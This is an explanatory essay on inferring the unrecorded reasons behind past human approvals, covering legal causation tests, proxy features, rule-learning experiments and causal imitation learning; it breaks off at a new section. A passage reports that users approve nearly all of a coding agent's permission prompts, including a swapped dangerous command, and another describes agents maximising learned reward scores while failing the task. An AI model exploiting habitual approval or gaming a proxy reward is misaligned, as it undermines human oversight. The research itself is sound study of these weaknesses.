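# Recovering the unrecorded reasons behind past human approvals

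## What does a record of approvals leave out?

Organisations keep records of what their people approved and refused, including purchase requests, expense claims, software changes and, more recently, actions that AI agents ask permission to take. Each entry lists some features of the case, such as the amount or the supplier, and a verdict, meaning the approval or refusal. Few records include the reasons of the approver, the person who gave the verdict. This gap does little harm while people use the record only to look up what happened. It matters more once someone trains a model or program on the record to judge new cases, because this learner has only features and verdicts, with nothing to mark which features the approvers cared about.

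Nunes, Chen and colleagues, in *Transparent Provenance Derivation for User Decisions* (2012), judged it unrealistic in many circumstances to expect people to write down the reasons behind every decision. Their work was on provenance, the documentation of how a piece of data came about. In one of their examples, a research group reviews a year's spending on conferences because it wants to cut it. The group still has the bookings, but each one was a choice between options that differed in price, duration, location and facilities, and a traveller's preferences could conflict. A traveller might want to spend little, for example, but also to share a hotel with a colleague who has expensive tastes. Someone who knows the traveller's general preferences still can't tell from them why a particular trip cost what it did.

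The running example is a purchasing department. Its record has four columns besides the verdict: whether the firm has used the supplier before, whether the price is under £5,000, whether a quotation came with the request, and whether the request is a rush. The approver grants a request if the supplier has passed a security check and refuses it otherwise, but the record has no column for the check.

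### Three senses of "reason"

"The reason" for one of these approvals could mean several things. The operative reason is the consideration that actually moved the approver, so changing it could have changed the verdict. A consideration is any fact about a case that could count for or against approval. Here, the operative reason is the passed check. The stated reason is the one the approver gives, at the time or later, such as "we've used them for years". An inferred reason is one that another person, or a piece of software, attributes to the approver based on the record. An auditor who notices that every repeat supplier was approved might infer that familiarity was the reason. The stated and inferred reasons would then both be wrong, even though their agreement looks like corroboration.

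The reasons for which someone acts are usually called "motivating reasons", though the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls them "operative reasons", as *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts these with normative reasons, which favour an action whether or not anyone acts on them. In its example, a Chancellor has a good reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor might bring in the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A person can also recognise two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. So an analyst who finds a good reason for a past approval has found something that could have moved the approver, but hasn't shown that it did.

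An operative reason can be false. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona, that she has been unfaithful, is false, but he believes it. Similarly, a purchasing approver may pass a request in the mistaken belief that the supplier has cleared its check. An investigator who later looks up the real result will find an approval that seems to break the approver's own rule, although the approver followed that rule based on what they believed at the time.

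Courts have long had to separate the reason behind a decision from the stated one, because discrimination cases often depend on the difference. In *London Borough of Lewisham v Malcolm* (2008), Lord Bingham said in the House of Lords that the court must find the reason that operates on the decider's mind, which "may not be the reason given" and may not be the only one. A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. In the US Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), employers who had fired gay and transgender workers argued that the workers would themselves say they were fired for being gay or transgender, not because of their sex. The court answered that how people talk in conversation doesn't settle the matter. People asked for a reason tend to name one thing, which may be only one of several that made the difference. Approvers may also misreport their reasons without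 meaning to mislead.

Inferred reasons have a different weakness, which the method of Nunes and colleagues illustrates. Their software simulates a person's decision from the options available, the person's recorded preferences and psychological findings about how people choose. If the result matches the recorded choice, the software stores the simulated reasoning as an explanation. In their main example, a researcher must pick hospital sites for a drug trial that needs at least 20 patients, with a budget of £600,000 and at most 80 days for local approval. Site A has 30 patients at £25,000 each, which is over budget. Site B (27 patients at £22,000) and site C (22 at £27,000) both cost £594,000, but approval takes 60 days at B and 45 at C. A researcher would pick C if speed mattered most and B if patient numbers did.

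Suppose the record shows that a researcher chose C. A simulation that puts speed first makes the same choice, so speed becomes the inferred reason. But the researcher would also have chosen C if he had worked with the staff there before and liked them, a reason that appears nowhere in the table. The paper rightly claims only a "plausible explanation" for a match of this kind.

### Would the verdict have differed?

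The usual test for an operative reason is whether the approver would have given a different verdict if that consideration alone had been different. The US Supreme Court described this as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Suppose the purchasing department approved a request from a supplier that the firm had used before and that had passed its check. The approver would have refused if the supplier had failed the check, so the check was an operative reason. The approver would still have approved a new supplier that passed the check, so previous use was not an operative reason, however often it appears alongside approvals.

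Several considerations can pass this test at once. The court gave the example of a collision in which one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. Each mistake may be a cause without which the collision would not have happened. Reasons can also make a difference only in combination. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*, an earlier case the court discussed, a company refused to hire women with young children but favoured women over men in its hiring overall. Sex made the difference there only together with parenthood, and the company could accurately have described its policy as one about motherhood.

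The test is too strict where two grounds would each have been enough. Suppose a request comes from an unchecked supplier and also breaks the department's budget, and either fault alone would bring a refusal. Correcting only one fault would leave the refusal in place, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither ground was operative. This is why the definition above says that changing an operative reason *could* have changed the verdict, as it would have here if the other fault had been absent. Similarly, under American law since 1991, an employee can establish liability by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, sometimes even if the employer would have decided the same way without it.

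In other cases the test is too loose. Mr Malcolm, the tenant in the Lewisham case, had schizophrenia, and he sublet his council flat while he was not taking his medication. When the council sought to recover the flat, Lord Bingham accepted that Mr Malcolm would probably not have sublet but for his illness. He still held that the council's reason was the subletting and had nothing to do with the illness, which the council seems not to have known about when it began proceedings. An approver's operative reasons are among the things the approver was responding to, but the test also picks out earlier causes of those things. Holding the rest of the case fixed usually excludes these earlier causes. If Mr Malcolm had sublet the flat without being ill, the council would have acted in the same way.

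We can't always remove one possible reason and hold the rest fixed. In 2001 the House of Lords considered the case of Khan, a police sergeant who had brought discrimination proceedings and whose Chief Constable then declined to give him a reference. He would have received one if he hadn't brought the proceedings. According to the law firm Thompsons, in its note *Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police v Khan*, the Lords thought the "but for" test set too low a threshold, and Lord Nicholls located the reason in the Chief Constable's wish to protect his position in the litigation. Removing the sergeant's claim would also remove the litigation that worried the Chief Constable. When two possible reasons are this closely bound, choosing between them requires other evidence of what the decider had in mind.

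In a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Khan v Royal Mail Group Ltd* (2014), Lord Nicholls asked what the person's reason was, "consciously or unconsciously". He called this a subjective test, unlike causation. Lord Bingham called his own test objective. The two tests are closer than these labels suggest, because both judges were asking about the decider's mind and neither treated the decider's own account as conclusive.

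### Approvals given from habit

There may be no reason to recover. Some approvals come from habit, and the approver may not have been responding to anything about the particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example, adapted from Warren Quinn, of a person who turns on a radio simply because they are disposed to, and who sees nothing to be said for doing it. This person seems not to be acting for a reason. The disposition explains the action, much as habit explains approving something unread, but it isn't a consideration that the person weighed.

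Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic concedes, so the figure doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse in that setting.

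Better evidence comes from an experiment that in effect ran the counterfactual test on live approvals. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The rest approved it, so changing the command from harmless to dangerous did not change their verdict. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if testers were increasingly approving out of habit.

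There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and some may have read the command without seeing the danger. They also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. And Anthropic published the figures to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automated check. Even so, ignorance alone doesn't easily explain the drop over a session, unless the testers who met the swap late happened to be worse at spotting danger.

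Some approvals involve no fresh decision by anyone. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A person who writes such a rule may have a good reason for it. A buyer who studied a supplier's papers in March and has approved its requests without review ever since may have one too. Neither reason is about the request that arrives in October. If the log shows these approvals in the same form as considered ones, a learner will treat them alike, and an analyst who looks for a case-specific reason behind each can usually find a feature that fits. A program that approved every permission prompt would match 97% of the users' verdicts without using any reasons.

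### Unmarked and absent reasons

When an operative reason does exist, a record can fail to show it in two ways. Suppose a second approver in the purchasing department refuses every request that comes without a quotation. The record has a column for quotations, but nothing distinguishes it from the columns on price, urgency and previous use. This approver's reason is an unmarked reason, because the record contains it as a feature but doesn't label it as the reason. The first approver's reason, the security check, is an absent reason, because the record does not contain it in any form.

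Unmarked and absent reasons need different remedies. To recover an unmarked reason, someone has to work out which of the existing columns mattered, and a learner that settles on the right one has all it needs to judge the next request. If the reason is absent, no weighting of the four columns will give the approver's rule, so someone has to get the missing information by asking the approver or finding the department's security files. An inference method like the one in Nunes and colleagues has the same limit, since it works from the options and preferences on file. If a researcher liked the staff at one hospital, that preference would be absent from the file, but the simulation would still return an explanation.

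Absent reasons often go unnoticed because the record contains a proxy feature, which is a recorded feature that accompanied the operative reason in past cases but is not the reason itself. Unmarked reasons can have proxies too. For example, if rush requests seldom come with quotations, the rush column will partly track the second approver's refusals. But when the reason is absent, a learner using only the existing record can do no better than a proxy.

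The first approver's counts show how good a proxy can look. Of 100 past requests, 62 came from suppliers that had passed the check and 38 from suppliers that had not.

| | Passed the security check | Had not passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has used the supplier before | 60, all approved | none |
| Supplier is new | 2, both approved | 38, all refused |

The record has the rows of this table but not its columns. A learner sees 60 repeat suppliers, all approved, and 40 new ones, of which 38 were refused and two were approved for no visible reason. The rule "approve repeat suppliers" matches 98 of the 100 verdicts. Its two errors are refusals of new suppliers that had in fact passed, which would cause the firm some delay and perhaps lose it a good price. A model can therefore be accurate and still miss the approver's reason entirely, as this one does.

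The rule would do harm in the top-right cell, where a repeat supplier has not passed the check. The firm might have used the supplier for years before it introduced checks, or the supplier's clearance might have lapsed. The approver would refuse the request, but the rule would approve it. The record holds no such case, so the 98 matches are no evidence of how well the rule would perform there.

Adding the missing column would only partly solve the problem. The record would then include the reason for the approvals, but nothing would mark it as the reason. The column would explain why the two new suppliers were approved, and the rule "approve if the supplier has passed the check" would match all 100 verdicts. But "approve if the supplier has passed the check or the firm has used it before" would also match them all, and under that rule the unchecked repeat supplier would still get the order.

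## Why can a model predict the verdicts and still miss the reasons?

Two rules still matched all 100 verdicts after the missing column was added to the purchasing record, and only one of them was the approver's. A researcher can test which kind of rule a learner picks up if the reasons that decided each case are already certain. Real records seldom offer that certainty, so Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a record. He invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, wrote a program to generate claims and decide them by fixed rules, and trained neural networks on the results. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the output agrees with the recorded verdicts. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*,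 repeated the experiment with newer software and measured more closely what the networks had missed.

### The welfare-benefit experiment

A claim succeeds only if it meets all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
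5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features determine whether these conditions are met. Bench-Capon added 52 features irrelevant to the verdict to test whether they would mislead the networks. The record therefore contains every reason for the verdict but doesn't mark which features matter.

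The training record had 1,200 granted claims and 1,200 refused ones. For each condition, the program generated 200 refused claims that failed it and filled in their other features at random, so most refused claims failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and tested them on 2,000 new claims generated in the same way. The networks gave the right verdict on 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the new claims, respectively.

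He then built claims that met the other five conditions and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100, for men and for women. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted the benefit at almost any age, including to small children. The three-layer network, which was the least accurate, did respond to age, but its age thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. When he varied the distance to the hospital in the same way, all three networks granted almost every claim.

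Steging and colleagues turned these probes into dedicated test sets, in which only one chosen condition determines the verdict. Each set had 40,000 claims, and the researchers repeated the data generation, training and testing 50 times. Their networks again scored about 99% on ordinary tests, but about 50% on the patient-distance set, which a program would get by granting every claim. They scored between 50% and 53% on the age set, where granting every claim would have scored 42.5%.

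### How four conditions did the work of six

Bench-Capon attributed this to the refused claims, which often fail several conditions, so a network can refuse them correctly after learning only some of the conditions. Suppose a network has learned only the spouse condition and treats the other five as met. It will correctly refuse the 200 claims designed to fail the spouse condition. If a randomly filled-in claim fails any given condition half the time, 500 of the other 1,000 claims that should be refused will also fail the spouse condition, bringing the total to 700 correct refusals out of 1,200. By the same reasoning, a network that has learned two conditions gets 1,000 right, one that has learned three gets 1,125, and one that has learned four gets 1,175. The network also gets all 1,200 grants right, because a granted claim meets every condition. With four of the six conditions, it therefore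 makes 25 errors in 2,400 claims, an accuracy of just under 99%.

The real data made it even easier to score well without learning every condition, because refused claims failed more conditions than Bench-Capon assumed. Steging and colleagues put the average at 4.1, whereas his assumption of one half implies 3.5. A randomly generated claimant, for instance, has enough contributions only six times in 32 and is under the capital limit about three times in ten. On the value ranges used in the replication, a network that applied the other four conditions perfectly but ignored age and distance would be right about 99.8% of the time. Learning those two as well would therefore raise its score on an ordinary accuracy test by only about 0.2 percentage points.

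*Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a later description of the dataset, ranks distance as the condition expected to be hardest to learn and age as the second hardest. A long journey counts against an in-patient's spouse but in favour of an out-patient's, so a network can't use either distance or patient type to predict the verdict until it has learned how they combine.

Other kinds of learner have left out other conditions. In the same description, a rule-learning program reached high accuracy on the benefit data with rules that did not include contributions. If the benefit office had used both programs to explain its decisions, it would have got two different accounts of its own policy, even though both models were accurate.

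### Refusals with a single fault

Bench-Capon also generated a second set of refusals, in which each claim failed exactly one of the six conditions. He first used these to test the networks he had already trained, and their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so these networks had probably not fully learned even four.

He then trained new networks on one-fault refusals. The three-layer network never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on the one-fault test and still scored 99% on the original one. They handled age much better, with the right gap between the sexes. But they began granting the benefit at 45 for women and 50 for men, 15 years too early in both cases.

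In the replication, Steging and colleagues ran both kinds of training record at the original size and again with 50,000 claims. These are their results for the network with one hidden layer, as percentages of correct verdicts:

| Refusals in the training record | Claims | Ordinary test | One-fault test | Age set | Patient-distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several faults possible | 2,400 | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
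| Exactly one fault | 2,400 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Several faults possible | 50,000 | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| Exactly one fault | 50,000 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

At the original size, one-fault training lowered the network's score by three points on the ordinary test and raised it by 36 on the patient-distance set. Anyone who compared the two networks by ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that ignored distance. Training on twenty times as many claims of the original kind raised the patient-distance score only to 64%, well below the score achieved with 2,400 claims with one-fault refusals.

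The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's conditions to age and distance and removed the noise features, networks trained on 50,000 claims scored about 98% or better on both dedicated test sets, even when refused claims could fail both conditions. With only two conditions, a refused claim can fail at most one more than is needed for refusal.

Refusals of claims with only one fault help because they approximate the counterfactual test using recorded cases. If a claim fails only the distance condition, meeting that condition would have turned the refusal into a grant, and no other feature can account for the verdict. If a claim has four faults, a learner can explain the refusal by whichever fault is easiest to spot, as it can with the purchase request that was both unchecked and over budget.

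Bench-Capon saw a case for thinking that a real record would look more like the second kind than the first, since people with no chance of a benefit seldom claim it, and those who are refused will mostly have fallen just short on one or two conditions. He gave this argument little weight because it assumes that claimants understand the rules. The same doubt applies to purchase requests. Staff who know what the approver looks for will send in requests with one fault at most, while newcomers may send in requests with several. An analyst who doesn't know the approver's reasons can't count the faults to find out which kind of record they have.

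### The same failure under Dutch tort law

The benefit rules are fictional, so Steging and colleagues also tried a real statute. Under the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage if they caused it by an unlawful act that can be imputed to them, provided that the rule they broke was meant to protect against that kind of damage. An act can be imputed to a person if it results from their fault, or from a cause for which the law or common opinion holds them responsible. The researchers reduced these provisions to ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 possible cases. In 112 of those cases, the person must repair the damage.

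Networks trained on 500 cases, half of them with a duty, scored between 98% and 99% on a general test. A separate test of imputability used 128 cases that met every other condition, and in 16 of these the act was not imputable. The paper reports that the three-layer network wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, but the 91% accuracy it reports for the same test implies a rate nearer two-thirds. On either figure, the network had largely failed to learn a condition on which liability depends.

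A model may miss a reason because few cases depend on that reason alone. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training record with 250 cases without a duty would contain about four of this kind. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered practically every possibility, scored close to 100% on all the tests, but the researchers point out that anyone with a complete list of cases could look up the answer.

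### A test that needs the answer first

Steging and colleagues generalise their procedure into a three-step test of a model's rationale, meaning the knowledge that could justify its decisions. The tester first measures accuracy as usual, and continues only if it is good enough for the purpose. An expert in the field then chooses a condition that ought to matter and builds a dedicated test set for it. The set consists of contrast cases, for which two candidate reasons give different verdicts. Finally, the tester runs the model on the set and compares its outputs with the right answers. If the model does badly, the tester can change the training record, as with the one-fault refusals, and train again. The test works on any kind of model because it uses only inputs and outputs.

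The expert's step requires someone who already knows which conditions ought to matter, and a record without reasons does not supply that knowledge. In 1993, Bench-Capon could tell that his networks had missed two conditions only because he had written all six, and he concluded that a network's success was "no guide as to the correctness of the rationale". He also tried to find the conditions without using his knowledge of them. The raw weights did not suggest that a claimant's sex mattered more than some of the noise features. When he trained a network in reverse, with the verdict as input and the features as output, two noise features ranked above sex, while distance and patient type barely registered. He thought such an analysis might help to check a hypothesis about the reasons but was much less useful for forming one.

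A tester with a good list of conditions still learns only about those conditions. In the purchasing department, an expert could build requests that separate price from urgency and find that the learner handles them perfectly. To build a similar test for the security check, someone would have to know that the approver looked at security checks, and they would need a column that the record doesn't have.

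When the rules are written down, programming them directly avoids the problem. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a system built this way for a Dutch insolvency provision that lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed creditors. The structure of the provision is coded by hand, while language models extract the facts of a case and use past court judgments to help judge vaguer terms, such as whether a transaction was voluntary. On ten test cases, the system handled most criteria reasonably well but struggled to judge whether the parties knew that creditors would suffer. Ten cases are too few to show how reliable it is. The approach also depends on a statute that lists its own conditions, so it can't be used for an approver who never wrote any down.

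### Proxies in records that nobody designed

Invented data can't show how often real records mislead a learner in this way, but it clearly happens. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. A project in the mid-1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Following the rule would have been dangerous, since hospitals would have sent these patients home without that treatment.

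The most accurate model in that project was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. They could see the asthma rule in the readable program and remove it, but they could not tell what similar problems were hidden in the network. The pneumonia record lists deaths rather than verdicts, but as with a record of approvals, the models lacked the reason behind the outcomes. Asthma patients did well because they received intensive care, which was not an input, so asthma stood in for it. Doctors noticed because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so here too the discovery depended on someone who knew the right answer.

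Court records are closer to approvals because the model has to predict a verdict. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that models predicting the court's verdicts from case text could rely on surface signals that were statistically useful but legally irrelevant. Some of these signals came from how researchers had assembled the collection of cases. The team identified such signals with a legal expert's help and trained models not to rely on them. The adjusted models relied more on the passages experts had marked as relevant than models trained only for prediction did. Published judgments are unusually rich records because courts give their reasons in writing, but a model trained to predict the outcome from the facts doesn't use those reasons.

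A proxy can also be a consequence of the verdict. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a learner that imitates a human driver and can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The learner may associate braking with the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. Once the learner is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start. It would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information. Approval records contain many proxies of this kind. If the purchasing system assigns an order number as soon as a request is approved, a learner that sees the order-number column can reproduce every past verdict but will be useless on a new request, which has no number yet.

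The same confusion arises when people compare two examples instead of approving or refusing one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained models on such comparisons to score how well a simulated agent was behaving. The models predicted held-out preferences with very little error. But agents trained to maximise the scores moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where they scored highly while doing badly at the task. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the situation all made this worse. Training an agent to maximise a learned score tests the score more severely than a new batch of ordinary cases does, because it pushes the agent towards situations where the proxy no longer matches the real reason.

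### What language models change

The benefit networks were small and learned only from the record, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of general knowledge and can simply be told the rule. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested seven language models on puzzles in which witnesses accuse one another of lying, and stated the rule for whom to believe. The models often failed, even on simple puzzles, though all seven date from January 2025 or before, so these results are dated. The puzzles also show that a model can score well without applying the rule. In the set with branching accusations, the right answer was "yes" only 8.85% of the time, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 91%.

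Newer experiments test more directly which inputs a model uses. *Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sets of four questions that pair each of two rules with each of two cases, chosen so that the right answer changes whenever either the rule or the case changes. In one such set, one model gave the same answer to all four questions, while a second model's answers changed with the case but not with the rule. Both got two out of four right, so ordinary scoring would rate them equal.

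Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model on arithmetic decision rules and tested it on rules it had not seen. It answered 57% to 58% of ordinary questions correctly but got all four questions right in only 10% to 13% of the crossed sets. They warn against reading too much into that drop, because a model that is right about half the time will seldom get four answers right in a row. Comparing each new rule with the most similar rule in the training data is more informative. Where the two rules gave the same answer, fine-tuning raised accuracy from a little over 40% to 71%. Where they gave different answers, it raised accuracy by 13 points with one set of training rules and lowered it by two points with another. Much of the improvement therefore came on questions where the old rule's verdict was also right under the new rule.

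Bench-Capon's remedy seems to carry over to a model that reads a situation, with the rule written into it, and picks an action. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes training such a model on pairs of situations that differed in exactly one condition, such as whether an exception applied, so that the right action flipped. Each pair is like a one-fault refusal alongside the matching approval. The share of pairs in which the model got both right rose from about 0.30 to 0.987. The researchers don't claim that the model follows rules, because they changed only the facts and never the rule. A model could pass by learning the pattern of these particular situations.

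Unlike the 1993 networks, language models also write out grounds for their answers, but those grounds can be faulty even when the verdict is right. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked the written reasoning of six language models on questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. In its opening example, two answers correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it for a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy didn't cover it. Among answers with the right verdict, an average of 40.2% gave incomplete or inconsistent grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

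The average is probably somewhat too high, because people who reviewed a sample of the automatic labels found that the software had recognised only 78.5% of the answers whose grounds were complete. The six models were also open-weight and small to moderate in size. Within each family the larger model did better, so the strongest current systems may well leave fewer gaps. Zhao and colleagues measure only the grounds that a model states, which they distinguish from the factors that influenced its answer, so a model that writes about the waiver may still have rejected the claim for some other reason.

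## What can be learned from a verdict whose reason is unknown?

A missing reason does not always mislead a learner, and two bodies of theory specify when it does. Causal imitation learning provides a test for whether a learner can do as well as an approver who knew something the record leaves out. Formal models of legal precedent apply when the reason is in the record but not marked as the reason, and they identify the new cases that an unexplained verdict already settles.

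### Copying an expert who sees more

Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying a demonstrator's recorded actions. The program gets no score for how well each action turned out, so it relies on the demonstrator being good at the task. The usual methods also assume that the learner has all the information the demonstrator used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022, dating from 2020) drops this assumption. Its motivating example is drone recordings of highway traffic. The recordings give the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights, which drivers also respond to. Similarly, an approver may know the result of a security check that is missing from the learner's data.

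A toy version of the driving problem shows how badly copying can go. Every quantity is 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded positions and speeds, L for the tail light of the car in front, X for the driver's action and Y for the reward, which the learner never sees. U is a random influence on the tail light. Z and U are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and ¬ turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Three rules fix everything else:

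- L = Z ⊕ U
- X = Z ⊕ ¬L
- Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

There are four equally likely situations:

| Z (recorded) | U (hidden) | L (hidden) | X, the driver's action (recorded) | Y, the reward (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver earns 1 every time, and the opposite action would have earned 0 every time. The learner sees only the columns for Z and X. For each value of Z, the driver chose 1 in one row and 0 in the other, so the driver appears to take each action half the time regardless of Z. A learner that copies this behaviour exactly will choose at random, take the right action half the time, and earn an average reward of 0.5.

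More data would not help, because the learner already knows the exact frequencies. A cleverer way of using Z would not help either. Substituting the first rule into the third gives Y = X ⊕ U, so the right action depends only on U. Z carries no information about U, so every policy based on Z alone earns 0.5.

### Causal diagrams and the π-backdoor criterion

A causal diagram has a point for each quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another if the first directly helps to determine the second. The diagram does not show how strong the influence is or what form it takes. In the driving example, arrows run from the tail light to both the driver's action and the reward, and from the action to the reward. The action and the reward can therefore be associated both because the action affects the reward and because the tail light affects both. Holding a common cause fixed removes the association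 it creates, but two causes of the same effect become associated when that effect is held fixed. For example, if a lamp can be dark because of a blown bulb or a power cut, someone who sees a dark lamp and learns that the power is on can conclude that the bulb has blown.

Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the record, one policy that matches the expert's results in every world that fits the diagram. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each combination of recorded features. In symbols, the policy π must satisfy

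P(y | do(π); M) = P(y; M)

for every causal model M that fits the diagram, where do(π) means that π now makes the decisions instead of the expert. The definition is about the distribution of outcomes. It does not require the learner to take the same action as the expert in each case.

The test for imitability is called the π-backdoor criterion. First remove every arrow that leaves the action X, and call the resulting diagram G*. This leaves only the connections between action and outcome that do not run through the action's own effects. A set of features **Z** passes if

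**Z** ⊆ Pa(Π) and (Y ⊥ X | **Z**) in G*,

where Pa(Π) is the set of recorded features that the policy may use, and the second condition means that X and Y are independent in G* once **Z** is known. In words, the learner needs recorded features that, once known, make the expert's action uninformative about the outcome, apart from what the action itself brings about. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The learner can then simply copy the expert's frequencies, so that π(x | **z**) = P(x | **z**).

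Copying works in that situation because, among cases with the same values of **Z**, an action has the same results on average whether the learner or the expert chooses it. The learner also chooses each action as often as the expert did, so the outcomes come out the same overall:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(**z**) P(x | **z**) P(y | x, **z**) = P(y), summing over **z** and x.

In the driving example, no set passes the test. The path from the action back through the tail light to the reward stays open, because the drone did not record the tail light.

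### The security check

In the purchasing department, X is the verdict, Y is how the purchase turns out, and the hidden consideration is whether the supplier passed its security check. The check affects the verdict, and it also affects the outcome because a supplier that has not passed is more likely to cause a breach. None of the four recorded columns blocks the path linking the verdict to the outcome through the check, so the approver's performance is not imitable.

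In the earlier counts, the approver granted all 60 requests from repeat suppliers and two of the 40 from new ones. A learner that copied these frequencies would approve every repeat supplier and a random 5% of new ones. On a new batch with the same mix, it would approve 62 requests on average, as the approver did. Both new suppliers the approver accepted had passed the check, but of the two the learner would accept on average, 1.9 would not have passed.

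Suppose instead that there was no check, and the approver granted requests from new suppliers only on days with little other paperwork. The record could be identical. The approver's workload affects only the verdict, so the two new suppliers that the learner picks at random should do as well, on average, as the two that the approver picked. Imitation is then safe in the limited sense that the firm gets the same results as before. The learner will still approve different requests than the approver did, which may matter to the suppliers it turns down.

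Whether a consideration affects "how the purchase turns out" depends on what the firm counts as an outcome. If its insurer requires every approved supplier to have passed the check, approving an unchecked supplier is a bad outcome even if no breach follows. Better approvers probably consider more of the things that matter, so their unrecorded reasons are more likely to affect the outcome as well as the verdict, which is when copying fails.

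An unrecorded consideration can be harmless if the learner can work it out from what was recorded. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone can't hear. In the paper's toy model, the positions of the surrounding cars fully determine when a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on all sides can imitate the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, no policy scores more than 0.5, while the driver scores 1. Similarly, if the firm's security team passed suppliers by a fixed rule that used only the four recorded columns, a learner could reconstruct the result of each check.

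### Choosing which features to use

As with the dashboard light, giving the learner more inputs can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues altered the drone data to include the braking of a car in the left-hand lane. In this version, the tail light did not affect the outcome directly, so a learner could imitate the driver from the front car's speed alone. The left-hand car's braking depended on both the tail light and the weather, so using it as an input created an association between the driver's action and the weather, which also affected the outcome. The researchers measured how far the distribution of each learner's outcomes was from the driver's, with 0 meaning identical. The learner that used only the front car's speed scored 0.0018, and the one that used both inputs scored 0.2937.

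Restricting the learner to the recorded features the expert used can also fail. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams and compared ways of choosing the learner's inputs. In one diagram, the learner needed a feature that the expert had not used directly, because it carried information about a hidden cause. Leaving it out raised the average error from 0.05% to 0.20%. So even someone who knew which columns had influenced an approver might need to give the learner a different set if the approver had also used something unrecorded.

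Those errors are small because the researchers drew the models at random. When the criterion isn't met, the learner would fail in at least one world consistent with the diagram, but its error in the actual world may still be small. The exclusive-or example is a worst case, built so that the hidden variable holds all the useful information.

### Approvals that come in sequence

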